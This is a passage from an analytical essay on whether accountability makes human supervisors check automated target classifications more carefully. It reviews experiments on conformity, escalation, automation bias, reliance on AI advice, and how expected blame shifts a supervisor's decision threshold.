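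Whether this counts as premature commitment depends on what the colonel's opinion changes. If she looks at all the evidence and then confirms at a lower probability because he hates missed attacks, he has only moved her decision threshold. If she uses the time to think only of reasons why a truck might carry a bomb, not water, he has changed what she looks for. The experiment points towards the second case, since its participants came to agree with their partner partly through the thoughts they had while preparing.

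The students' partner was also only another participant with no power over them. Accountable participants were more nervous than the others but also reported having more fun. It is hard to know how far these results apply when the partner is a colonel who writes his subordinates' appraisals, although the advertising staff described earlier sometimes moved the same way.

### Defending a decision that is going wrong

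Bolstering can also affect later decisions. In an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), which Tetlock and colleagues summarise, decision-makers chose whether to put more resources into a failing policy. They invested most when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable participants found it harder to write off sunk costs and admit they had made a mistake.

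People could have pleased the sceptical board by abandoning the policy. They spent more on it instead, so defending their own record seems to have mattered more to them than agreeing with the board, as the model predicts for people who have committed themselves.

A supervisor could face a similar choice after her first shot. Suppose she confirms the hostile call, the weapon stops the truck, and a man climbs out and runs towards the gate. The software marks him as hostile too. If she holds fire and he turns out to be a water-truck driver, his survival will make it obvious that the first shot was wrong. If she fires again, she stays consistent with her first decision. Much like the most vulnerable people in Fox and Staw's experiment, she has a career to protect and expects a sceptical inquiry, so she may fire again partly to justify the first shot.

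The analogy is limited because Fox and Staw's participants were spending money on a policy, and killing a second person might frighten a supervisor far more than it reassures her. But in both cases the person must use new information to decide whether to continue something she started and will have to explain.

Whether reviewers focus on process or results may affect entrenchment. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports Simonson and Staw's (1992) finding that people accountable for their process escalated their commitment less. Critics of outcome accountability cite the same study as evidence that a focus on results makes escalation worse. Tetlock and Mellers describe how an intelligence analyst who cannot retreat from a bad forecast may insist that it was fundamentally right and only wrong about the timing. The supervisor might similarly maintain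 that the truck was an attack and that the driver lost his nerve.

### Making something of nothing

People with no position to defend can still err by trying too hard, as in the dilution experiment described earlier. When Tetlock and Boettger gave participants only the useful fact, a student's study hours, accountable participants predicted grades that lay 0.62 points from the average, and unaccountable ones 0.58. Adding worthless details reduced this distance to 0.11 among accountable participants and 0.32 among unaccountable ones. The details cut the useful fact's effect by more than four-fifths in the accountable group and by less than half in the unaccountable group. Predictions about whether a patient was a child abuser followed the same pattern.

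The students' notes show how this happened. One accountable student thought that never having dated anyone for longer than two months was a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt the person's grades. Another thought his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third inferred from his occasional tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well. The students had to justify a prediction, so they found reasons in whatever information they had.

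Accountable students also thought in more complex ways, as they do when they answer to a stranger in Tetlock's other experiments. The more complex thinkers let irrelevant details weaken their predictions most, and complexity accounted for part of the effect of accountability, although the statistical evidence for this was moderate. Accountable students were also less sure of their predictions. Complex thinking that reduces overconfidence in one task can thus reduce justified confidence in another. This is a reason to be careful with the complexity scores in the political experiment. Political questions have no answer key, so a high score shows that someone considered several sides, but not whether they judged well.

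In the grades experiment, students drew both favourable and unfavourable conclusions from irrelevant facts, which pulled the average back towards the middle. A supervisor who knows what her colonel expects might interpret every detail in the same direction, reading an open window as a way to throw something and a closed one as a way to hide. Irrelevant details would then strengthen the expected conclusion instead of diluting it. No experiment described here combines irrelevant details with a reviewer whose views are known, so this is only a guess.

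### Would a military reviewer make a supervisor think harder?

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability is most likely to make people think with effort and self-criticism when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a reviewer whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the reviewer wants an accurate answer, cares more about how they reached it than about a particular result, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Each of the supervisor's likely reviewers meets some of these conditions, but it is difficult to think of one who meets them all.

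She knows about the log in advance, which is nominally the right timing. But Hall and colleagues describe accountability as a state of mind, so a log she has stopped thinking about amounts to the late warning discussed earlier.

The decision-maker already knows the colonel's views. She may also be able to guess the mood of an outside panel, especially if newspapers have spent the week on a wrongful strike. Having several reviewers at once complicates her position further. If the colonel hates missed attacks and an investigator looks into civilian deaths, she knows what each would prefer, but no single answer would please both. She might then weigh both sides as carefully as if she were answering to someone whose views she didn't know. Or she might go along with the reviewer she will face first, who is probably the colonel.

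Reviewers may want things other than accuracy. The colonel wants the base to survive the night, and a criminal investigator wants to know whether the supervisor broke the law, which is separate from whether she was right about the truck. Tetlock and Mellers discuss analysts who defend a wrong forecast as "the right mistake", arguing that underestimating an enemy is much worse than overestimating one. This can be a sensible way to choose a threshold. But if the supervisor expects the colonel to accept this defence, she has less reason to find out whether the truck is a threat.

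It is hard to keep a review focused on method when a bad result prompted it. If the truck was carrying water, investigators will probably want to know exactly what she did in those ninety seconds, but if it was carrying a bomb, her colleagues may congratulate her without asking whether she called the liaison officer. Over time she could learn that her method matters only when the result is bad, which in effect makes her accountable for results.

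The requirement that reviewers be well informed conflicts with the requirement that the decision-maker not know their views. The people who best understand a ninety-second decision have made such decisions themselves, and they are likely to be her colleagues and superiors. An outside panel's views might be harder to predict, but a tidy log might also impress outsiders more easily.

Finally, military superiors have a formal right to ask questions, but people can still experience those questions as attacks. Patil and colleagues point out that a word or two can turn an order to defend one's views into a request to help someone understand them. They expect such signals to affect how people respond to accountability, but note that researchers have not fully studied many of these effects. A supervisor who takes a question as an accusation has good reason to start defending herself, and it is hard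 to take a criminal interview any other way.

### Judging the method or the result

Of these conditions, researchers have argued most about whether reviewers should judge the process or the outcome. Most laboratory studies have favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge other people's attitudes and found that process accountability led to better-calibrated probability estimates. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the things she calls 80 per cent likely are true.

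Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that people who answer for results feel pressure to do well but get no guidance on how to do it, and compared this to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. People who answer for their method know they will be safe if they follow a defensible procedure, so stress is less likely to make their thinking rigid. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found that participants who were accountable for their process considered more irrelevant information as well as more relevant information.

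Patil and colleagues doubt that organisations can learn much from such experiments. Laboratory researchers usually did not reveal what they considered a good process, so participants, like people answering to a reviewer with unknown views, had to look for a method that almost anyone would accept. Most real organisations publish their procedures, and someone who knows the approved procedure can conform to it even when it is a bad one. The laboratory comparisons may also have been unfair. Researchers typically promised process-accountable participants an interview about their thinking, while several, including Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, gave outcome-accountable participants only a bonus for good answers. Part of the advantage of process accountability might have come from feeling respected.

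A large forecasting tournament produced the opposite result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people for ten months as they estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and update their estimates until each question closed. Everyone in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course in forecasting methods. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

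Half of each process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading relevant news. The other half was based on fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful the written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it is

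2 × (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a permanent 50 per cent scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. If the supervisor accepts the software's estimate that the truck is 87 per cent likely to be hostile, she scores about 0.03 if it is and about 1.51 if it is not.

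The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. Outcome accountability did best, at 0.277, followed by the combined system at 0.297 and process accountability at 0.330. In a separate comparison, outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.282 and unaccountable ones 0.411. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these two groups were not well matched, because they had not randomly assigned people to the unaccountable group, so the second result is much weaker evidence that accountability itself helps.

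Among individual forecasters, outcome accountability had a small advantage over process accountability. The advantage appeared only on later questions, so people seem to have needed time to learn from their results.

### Why the tournament and the laboratory disagree

The most important difference is probably the opportunity to learn. Laboratory participants usually attended one session and could not use their results to improve. Forecasters who answered for outcomes received new accuracy scores about three times a month and could change an approach that was failing. Process-accountable forecasters also learned how events turned out, but did not receive their detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore varied feedback as well as the type of accountability.

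The tasks also differed. In the laboratory, researchers knew the right answer and usually the best way to reach it, so a sound method worked reliably. Forecasters were predicting world events, which kept changing, so a guideline that worked in September might be less useful in March. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who reported using the training guidelines were more accurate in all groups, so the guidelines were good. But rewarding people for using them produced worse forecasts than rewarding people for being right. The outcome group had learned the same guidelines and could depart from them when they seemed unhelpful.

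The effect of accountability may depend on the task. In another experiment that Patil and colleagues report, De Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that outcome accountability harmed performance on simple tasks that people could solve analytically, but improved it on tasks that required them to take in a whole pattern at once. The supervisor does both kinds of task, since combining the software's reliability with the liaison officer's list is analytical, while noticing that a truck is driving strangely depends on an overall impression.

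In the conditions that mattered most to the tournament result, the supervisor's situation is more like the laboratory than the tournament. She may make only a few real decisions, and her feedback is uneven. She soon learns whether a truck she let through was a threat, but she learns whether she was right to destroy one only if somebody examines the wreckage. Until then, she may count the decision as a success.

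A single result is also weak evidence of her judgement. Suppose she confirms five independent calls over a year, each 87 per cent likely to be correct. Even if she judges every probability perfectly, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent. An inquiry that looks only at that strike cannot distinguish her from a careless colleague. The tournament avoided this problem by averaging over 135 questions.

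Process accountability had one clear advantage in the tournament that might matter to a team. Other forecasters who read explanations by process-accountable people changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time, against 8.2 per cent for explanations by outcome-accountable people. Across all groups, 85 per cent of such changes improved accuracy. A supervisor who expects to explain her reasoning might therefore leave more useful notes for the next shift, even if her own decisions are no better.

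### When accountability changes nothing

Accountability may also have no effect at all. Hoffmann and colleagues report such a result in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. The strongest evidence of this kind from a workplace is *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026). In a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees, the researchers found no evidence that an accountability intervention narrowed the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees.

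The researchers had preregistered their analyses, and they think it unlikely that the study was too small or that managers ignored the message. Similar wording did change people's hypothetical decisions in a supplementary online experiment, but it had no detectable effect on these gaps when managers rated their own staff.

Rating an employee is very different from judging a truck, and managers rarely have to do it in ninety seconds. The researchers also measured a gap between groups of employees, and the managers could have thought harder without narrowing it. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about the evidence on conformity and entrenchment as much as the evidence on careful thinking, because both come largely from people making judgements with little at stake. Reminding supervisors of the log in a briefing might make them neither more careful nor more defensive.

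## Does accountability make people check what a machine tells them?

The supervisor sees the software's verdict first, so much depends on whether she then checks any other information. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people fail to do so. She had earlier worked with Tetlock on the experiment about university quotas and the death penalty.

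Forty students did simulated flying tasks with the help of an automated aid. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. The aid announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. The aid gave a wrong directive on six occasions out of a hundred, and a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed each error. The students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Almost a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

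On average, the students guessed that about 82 per cent of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they were not obeying it out of a belief that it was infallible. Those who made the most commission errors tended to say that the aid improved their accuracy and let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlations between these beliefs and commission errors were about 0.6. Skitka asked about these beliefs only after the task, so the students may have been describing how they had worked and not what made them work that way.

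The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it handled 88.67 of the hundred events correctly, compared with 83.68 for another 40 students who did the same tasks without it. The aid missed six events and gave wrong directives on six more, so a person who followed it exactly would have scored 88, barely less than the students who had it. On the six events that the aid missed, students with it overlooked an average of 2.44, while those without it overlooked 0.18.

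### Not looking, or looking and dismissing

A commission error can happen because the person never looks at the other evidence, or because she looks and decides that the machine is more reliable. Accountability should do more to prevent the failure to look, since people who expect to justify themselves ask for more information, as the students who judged job candidates did.

Skitka tried to find out whether the students in the flying simulation had discounted their gauges or failed to check them, by giving 70 other students a written emergency. A computer reports that an aircraft's first engine is on fire, while the gauges show that the second engine is failing, and the pilot must shut one down. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Overall they showed no preference for either source and mostly followed whichever was more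 reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulation had failed to check their gauges.

Students who were more closed-minded leaned slightly towards the computer, with a correlation of 0.26, as research on the need for closure would predict. But this was the only significant correlation among the many personality measures that Skitka tried, so it may be a chance result. People given a written scenario also learn exactly how far to trust each source, which an operator watching a grainy video at a console doesn't know.

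Skitka tested whether telling people to check an automated aid would reduce their errors, using 144 more students who worked alone or in pairs and received different training. Those told that they *could* verify the aid's directives made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six. Those told that they *must* made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen nor adding a second crew member whose job included monitoring the same gauges had an effect on commission errors. Training that described the two kinds of automation error and how people come to make them lowered the average to 2.59.

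So a rule that the supervisor must check the drone video, or a reminder on her screen, may achieve little by itself. Adding a second crew member also failed, which is more surprising because a colleague at the next console looks like a safeguard. But the colleague shared the task, and nobody had to explain anything to him. Skitka notes that people often make less effort when they share a job.

### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

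In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that varied accountability, again with students and a simulated flight task. Different groups had to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded, or how well they kept the symbol on its target. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not.

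This is the most direct evidence that accountability can make people check a machine, but it also shows how easily the benefit can disappear. People put their effort into whatever they will have to explain. A supervisor who expects to be asked why she needed eighty seconds is formally accountable, but the flight task gives no reason to think she will check more. The colonel with no patience for hesitation could create this kind of accountability without mentioning trucks.

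Accountability for accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, which most laboratory studies have found less helpful than being judged on one's method. It probably worked here because Skitka's participants knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who wanted to be accurate only had to look at them. The supervisor has no such instrument, so she could be accountable for accuracy, want very much to be accurate, and still spend her time on the wrong source.

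In his master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation, the flight-task experiment and a study of combat identification. He points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, since most experiments are short. He also suggests holding people accountable for chosen duties, because a drone operator cannot give full attention to navigation, reconnaissance and flight control at once. The flight-task results support that idea, but they also suggest that duties the reviewers leave out may get less care.

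### Pilots who felt accountable

Accountability might give students in a laboratory a reason to care that professionals already have. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays on simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Varying how accountable the pilots were made no significant difference to their performance.

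They then found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in commercial pilots and in a parallel experiment with students. In both groups, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to check that it was correct and made significantly fewer errors.

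It is tempting to conclude that felt accountability makes pilots check. But the researchers did not assign that feeling to anyone, so the pilots who had it may have differed from the others in many ways. An invented example shows how large a misleading difference could be. Suppose that 20 pilots are careful by habit and check 80 per cent of the automation's directives, while 20 are more relaxed and check 40 per cent. Feeling accountable has no effect on anyone's checking, but careful people are more likely to have the feeling, so 15 careful pilots and 5 relaxed ones report it. The pilots who feel accountable then check

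(15 × 80 + 5 × 40) / 20 = 70 per cent

of directives, and the others check

(5 × 80 + 15 × 40) / 20 = 50 per cent.

The 20-point gap comes entirely from differences among the pilots themselves. Checking everything during the flight could also have led pilots to conclude that they felt accountable, rather than the reverse. The researchers looked for the pattern only after their planned comparison had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

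The manipulation may have failed because airline pilots are already accountable. They answer to their employers and to regulators, and they know that investigators will study a crash in detail, so an experimenter who says she will ask about their decisions adds very little. The supervisor's decisions are also logged, and she answers to a chain of command and military law. If this explanation is right, another layer of review might change her behaviour as little as it changed the pilots', and the benefits found in students would overstate what an armed force could gain.

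A simpler explanation is that the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Its non-significant result among professionals does not establish that accountability fails with them, but it does mean that the only clear experimental benefits so far come from people with little else at stake.

### Combat identification with a poor aid

The combat identification study is closer to the supervisor's task. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 undergraduates to search images and identify targets in a simulated combat task, with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Only some participants were accountable. Those with the 60 per cent aid made more identification errors than those with the 80 per cent aid, but there was no such difference among accountable participants.

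Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may improve identification and reduce the harm that an unreliable aid does. That is a reasonable reading, but a vanished difference can come about in more than one way. Suppose a person follows the aid in a fraction *w* of cases and trusts her own eyes in the rest, where she is wrong at a rate *e*. If the aid is right at a rate *r*, her overall error rate is

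*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*e*.

With the 60 per cent aid, the first term is 0.4*w*, and with the 80 per cent aid it is 0.2*w*. If *w* and *e* are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups is 0.2*w*. This gap depends on how much people rely on the aid, not on how good their own judgement is.

Suppose people err 30 per cent of the time on their own and follow the aid half the time. With the poor aid they err 35 per cent of the time, and with the good one 25 per cent. If accountability leads them to ignore the aid, both groups err 30 per cent of the time and the gap disappears, but the group with the good aid gets worse while the other improves. If accountability instead leads people to check the aid and overrule it when it is wrong, the gap also shrinks, and both groups improve.

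A supervisor who learns to distrust all of a machine's hostile calls, instead of checking them, will spare some water trucks but let some bombs through. The combat task also doesn't show which mistakes became rarer, because it counts both firing on one's own side and failing to identify an enemy as identification errors.

The sample was also small. If Shah and Bliss divided the participants evenly, each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had 13 people. With groups this small, a real difference could easily fail to show up among the accountable participants.

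Wilkins says he ran a third experiment because the researcher had been present as an authority figure in earlier work, and most jobs have no such person nearby. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about it afterwards, and half were told that no data was being collected. The groups differed significantly in how many resources players shared and in the scores of both the player and the automated partner. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions or in how demanding they found the game.

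A promised interview can affect behaviour without anyone watching, which matters because a supervisor usually works without her reviewers in the room. But Wilkins compared the groups on eleven measures. With eleven independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 per cent. Three significant results are harder to attribute to chance than one. The comparison group had also been told that nothing they did would be recorded, which may have made the game seem pointless.

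### What the cadets add

Kahn and colleagues provide the only evidence here from people in military training. They did not vary accountability, but the differences between the cadets and 702 young members of the public suggest other possible explanations for careful use of a machine's advice.

In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, cadets switched from their own answer to a wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so 9 per cent of the time. These rates are lower than the estimates given earlier because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right.

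The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds with unlimited time, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so it seems harsh to call this a bias. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

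Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference to them. The matched members of the public responded to neither description. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas members of the public were clearly more likely to agree than disagree.

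Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains much of this, and also mention that cadets expect to use such systems in life-or-death situations during their careers. Anticipating that responsibility is close to accountability. But the cadets differed from the public in their training, their selection and the year they took part (2025 rather than 2022), so it is unclear from the study how much that expectation contributed.

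### Checking the suggestions of current AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments on how people check AI suggestions. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the mistakes. The workers had to accept each figure or mark it as wrong.

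Beck and colleagues varied three things. The AI's first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Half could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth.

The bonus is the nearest thing to outcome accountability in this experiment, and it made no meaningful difference. It was small, and most people could expect not to win it. It also lacked the social part of accountability, since nobody had to explain a decision to another person. A supervisor who risks her career has far more reason to care about the result, so we can infer little about her from this finding. But the experiment does show that an incentive to be accurate won't necessarily make people better at spotting a machine's errors, perhaps because the workers were already trying as hard as they could.

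Their success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught about 82 per cent of misspelt figures and 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of mistakes that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Most people can compare a number on a screen with a number in a table, and accountability might well persuade them to. But judging whether a lorry's route makes sense for a water delivery needs knowledge, and a worried supervisor who lacks it will spend longer checking without noticing more.

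The effect of having to type in the right figure matters more for the design of any review. Workers with this extra task rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference vanished when Beck and colleagues took the workers' characteristics into account. The extra effort mostly raised their threshold for saying that the machine was wrong.

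A form can do the same thing at the console if it lets the supervisor confirm a hostile call with one key but makes her write a paragraph to reject it. Requiring the paragraph looks like process accountability, and it may stop careless rejections. But it will also discourage her from overruling the software when she has doubts that she can't yet put into words, regardless of who would be blamed for overriding a correct call.

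In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made judgements about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. Expertise reduced this harm, but most of it remained. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of these questions and online workers on 75.5 per cent.

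### A good record and a first impression

The three opening figures in the emissions task were a test for something like a primacy effect, in which workers who had just seen three correct figures would trust the later ones too much. Workers spent longer on the opening tables (71 seconds on average, against 48 for the rest), but the AI's accuracy there made no real difference to how they treated it afterwards.

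Three examples are a short history, however, and the supervisor may have seen the software make hundreds of correct calls. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, makes a similar claim about current AI. It reports that people who used systems that gave direct answers relied on them more over time, and then had trouble noticing even obvious errors. This is one researcher's account of their own work, so it deserves less weight than the review.

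Workers' general attitudes to AI mattered more than the AI's early performance. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 workers a week before the task. The more sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, like the one among the pilots, but it suggests that two supervisors under identical review might check very differently because of what they already think of the machine.

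### Less time, more weight on the machine

The supervisor's deadline is likely to make her rely more on the 87 per cent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

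The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. The time limit made these errors larger, though not more frequent, because the experts relied more on the AI when they had less time.

Researchers often measure reliance of this kind with the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's own estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final answer, the weight is

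(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A weight of 0 means the supervisor ignored the software's advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose that, from the video alone, she puts the chance of a real threat at 47 per cent, then sees the software's estimate of 87 per cent and settles on 67. The weight is (67 − 47) / (87 − 47), or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, although general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI moved 54 per cent. In their own statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's, and more under time pressure.

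When two independent estimates are equally good, averaging them is usually sensible, so moving halfway toward advice is not in itself an error. It becomes a problem when people give the same weight to a bad estimate, or give advice more weight because they are hurried and not because it has improved.

Experts with more experience, and those more confident in the estimates they had made alone, relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident *while using it* relied on it more. So a supervisor's certainty when confirming may come partly from the software, and an investigator should not later treat it as a sign that she checked. The evidence on deadlines is mixed, though. Rosbach and colleagues mention earlier work in which people relied on automation less when time was critical.

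### When the hostile call comes first

The cadets and the pathologists had the protection of forming their own views before they saw the machine's. The supervisor lacks it because 87 is on the screen before she looks at the video, so the formula has no *I* for her. Procedures that make people decide first would supply one. Without an initial view, neither she nor anyone who examines the log can tell how far the number has moved her.

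Accountability might still lead her to call the liaison officer. The students who were held accountable for accuracy faced the most similar problem, since they had a directive and better evidence they could check. But they could read a gauge in a second, and their gauges were always right. Her call takes time, during which a real attacker gets closer.

It is possible to work out when the call is worth that time. Let *F* and *M* again be the costs of a wrongful strike and a missed attack, and *p* the probability of a real threat, and suppose that the liaison officer's list always settles the matter. The delay, however, means that she is too late to stop a fraction *d* of real attacks. Telephoning first then has an expected cost of *d* × *p* × *M*, against (1 − *p*) × *F* for confirming at once. She should telephone if

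*d* < (1 − *p*) × *F* / (*p* × *M*).

With *p* at 87 per cent and a wrongful strike four times as bad as a missed attack, the right-hand side is (0.13 × 4) / 0.87, or about 0.6. She should make the call unless the delay would make her miss more than about 60 per cent of real attacks. If she adopts the colonel's view that a missed attack is as bad as a wrongful strike, the threshold falls to about 15 per cent, so even a modest risk from delay is enough reason to skip the call.

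Her reviewer's preferences can therefore affect how much she checks as well as her threshold for firing. An investigator who cares about civilian deaths gives her a reason to make the call, while a colonel who fears truck bombs gives her a reason not to, even if both insist they want her to be careful.

After she calls, she still has to weigh the answer properly. If the liaison officer says that a delivery is due but he can't be sure this is the truck, her estimate should fall a long way, but having seen 87 may keep it too high. In Kruglanski and Freund's experiment, accountability reduced anchoring on numbers in a probability problem, which is some reason to hope for the same here. The experiments on automation mostly counted errors and checks rather than measuring how much a machine's percentage influences accountable people. On this evidence, a supervisor who expects to answer for being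 right is more likely to check the machine's hostile classification when checking is quick, but it is much less certain that she will then move far enough from 87.

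## Does a review blame the supervisor who overrode the machine or the one who agreed?

People who expect a review have good reason to avoid the mistakes that reviewers punish most. The supervisor can make two serious mistakes: confirming the software's call that a harmless truck is hostile, or overriding a correct call and letting an attack through. The prospect of review pushes her towards agreeing with the software if she expects harsher treatment for a wrong override, and towards overriding it if she expects harsher treatment for a wrongful strike. Reviewers can have this effect without intending it, because she acts on the treatment she expects.

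### How blame moves the threshold

By the threshold formula introduced earlier, the supervisor should confirm when the probability of a real threat exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a wrongful strike and *M* that of a missed attack. Those costs fall mainly on other people, and review adds a cost that falls on her. Let *C* be the blame she expects for a wrong confirmation and *R* the blame she expects for a wrong rejection. Her threshold is then

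(*F* + *C*) / (*F* + *C* + *M* + *R*).

Suppose that *F* is 60 and *M* is 40. Without review, her threshold is 60/100, or 0.60. Now suppose she thinks reviewers would partly blame the software for a wrongful strike, which adds 10 to *F*, but would blame her alone for overriding a correct call, which adds 50 to *M*. Her threshold falls to 70/160, or about 0.44. If she instead expects blame to add 50 to *F* and 10 to *M*, her threshold rises to 110/160, or about 0.69.

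If a truck is as likely to be hostile as harmless, the supervisor's expected loss without review is 0.5 × 60 = 30 for firing and 0.5 × 40 = 20 for holding fire, so she holds fire. Once she expects more blame for a wrong override than for wrongly agreeing with the machine, the expected losses are 35 for firing and 45 for holding fire, so she fires. She has examined no new evidence, and her estimate is still 0.5. Over a hundred such trucks, she would make about fifty wrongful strikes instead of missing about fifty attacks.

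An even-handed reviewer can also make her readier to fire. If she expects a penalty of 50 for either mistake, her threshold is 110/200, or 0.55, below the 0.60 she would use by herself. Equal penalties move any threshold towards one half. Review lowers the threshold whenever *C*/*R* is smaller than *F*/*M*. Here *F*/*M* is 1.5, so review will make her readier to fire unless reviewers punish a wrongful strike at least one and a half times as heavily as a missed attack.

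*C* and *R* also depend on how likely reviewers are to learn of each mistake. Everyone will learn of a bomb at the gate, but a wrongful strike may never come to light. Suppose that reviewers would punish a wrongful strike with 100 and a missed attack with 50, but discover only one wrongful strike in ten. She then expects blame of 10 for a wrongful strike and 50 for a missed attack, as in the first example. Her threshold is 0.44, even though her superiors could truthfully say that they treat wrongful strikes twice as severely as missed attacks.

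Expected blame can also discourage checking. A supervisor who would otherwise hold fire loses nothing by telephoning the liaison officer first. If blame has tipped her into firing, the delay may make her miss a real attack. Using the same numbers, and assuming that the liaison officer's list always settles the matter, she should telephone only if the delay would make her miss fewer than 35/45, or about 78 per cent, of real attacks. That limit is generous, but there was none without the added blame.

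### Watching someone follow a machine

Nobody seems to have asked military investigators whether they would blame a supervisor more for wrongly overriding a machine or for wrongly agreeing with it. The nearest evidence comes from people who watch or read about someone else using a machine's advice.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, started from a measure of how much a person contributes to a shared decision. Let *X* be the person's action and *Y* the machine's classification. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what she will do, measured in bits, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine displayed. Her responsibility is

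*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

The measure of responsibility is 0 if the supervisor always does what the machine indicates, and 1 if her actions have nothing to do with its output. Suppose the software marks half of all trucks as hostile, and she fires on nine in ten of those and one in ten of the others. *H*(*X*) is 1 bit and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is about 0.47, so her responsibility is 47 per cent. The measure does not distinguish good judgement from bad, since someone who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent.

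Douer and Meyer put 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with help from an alert system, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one about as accurate as the actor's own eyesight and one much more accurate. An ideal actor would have had 69 per cent of the responsibility with the weaker system and 12 per cent with the stronger one. The real actors had 81 and 49 per cent, so they followed the stronger system much less than they should have.

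Both students then rated the actor's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. Actors gave themselves 4.5 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the stronger, while observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1. Observers therefore adjusted their ratings less for the quality of the machine. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may likewise hold people responsible for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust a system.

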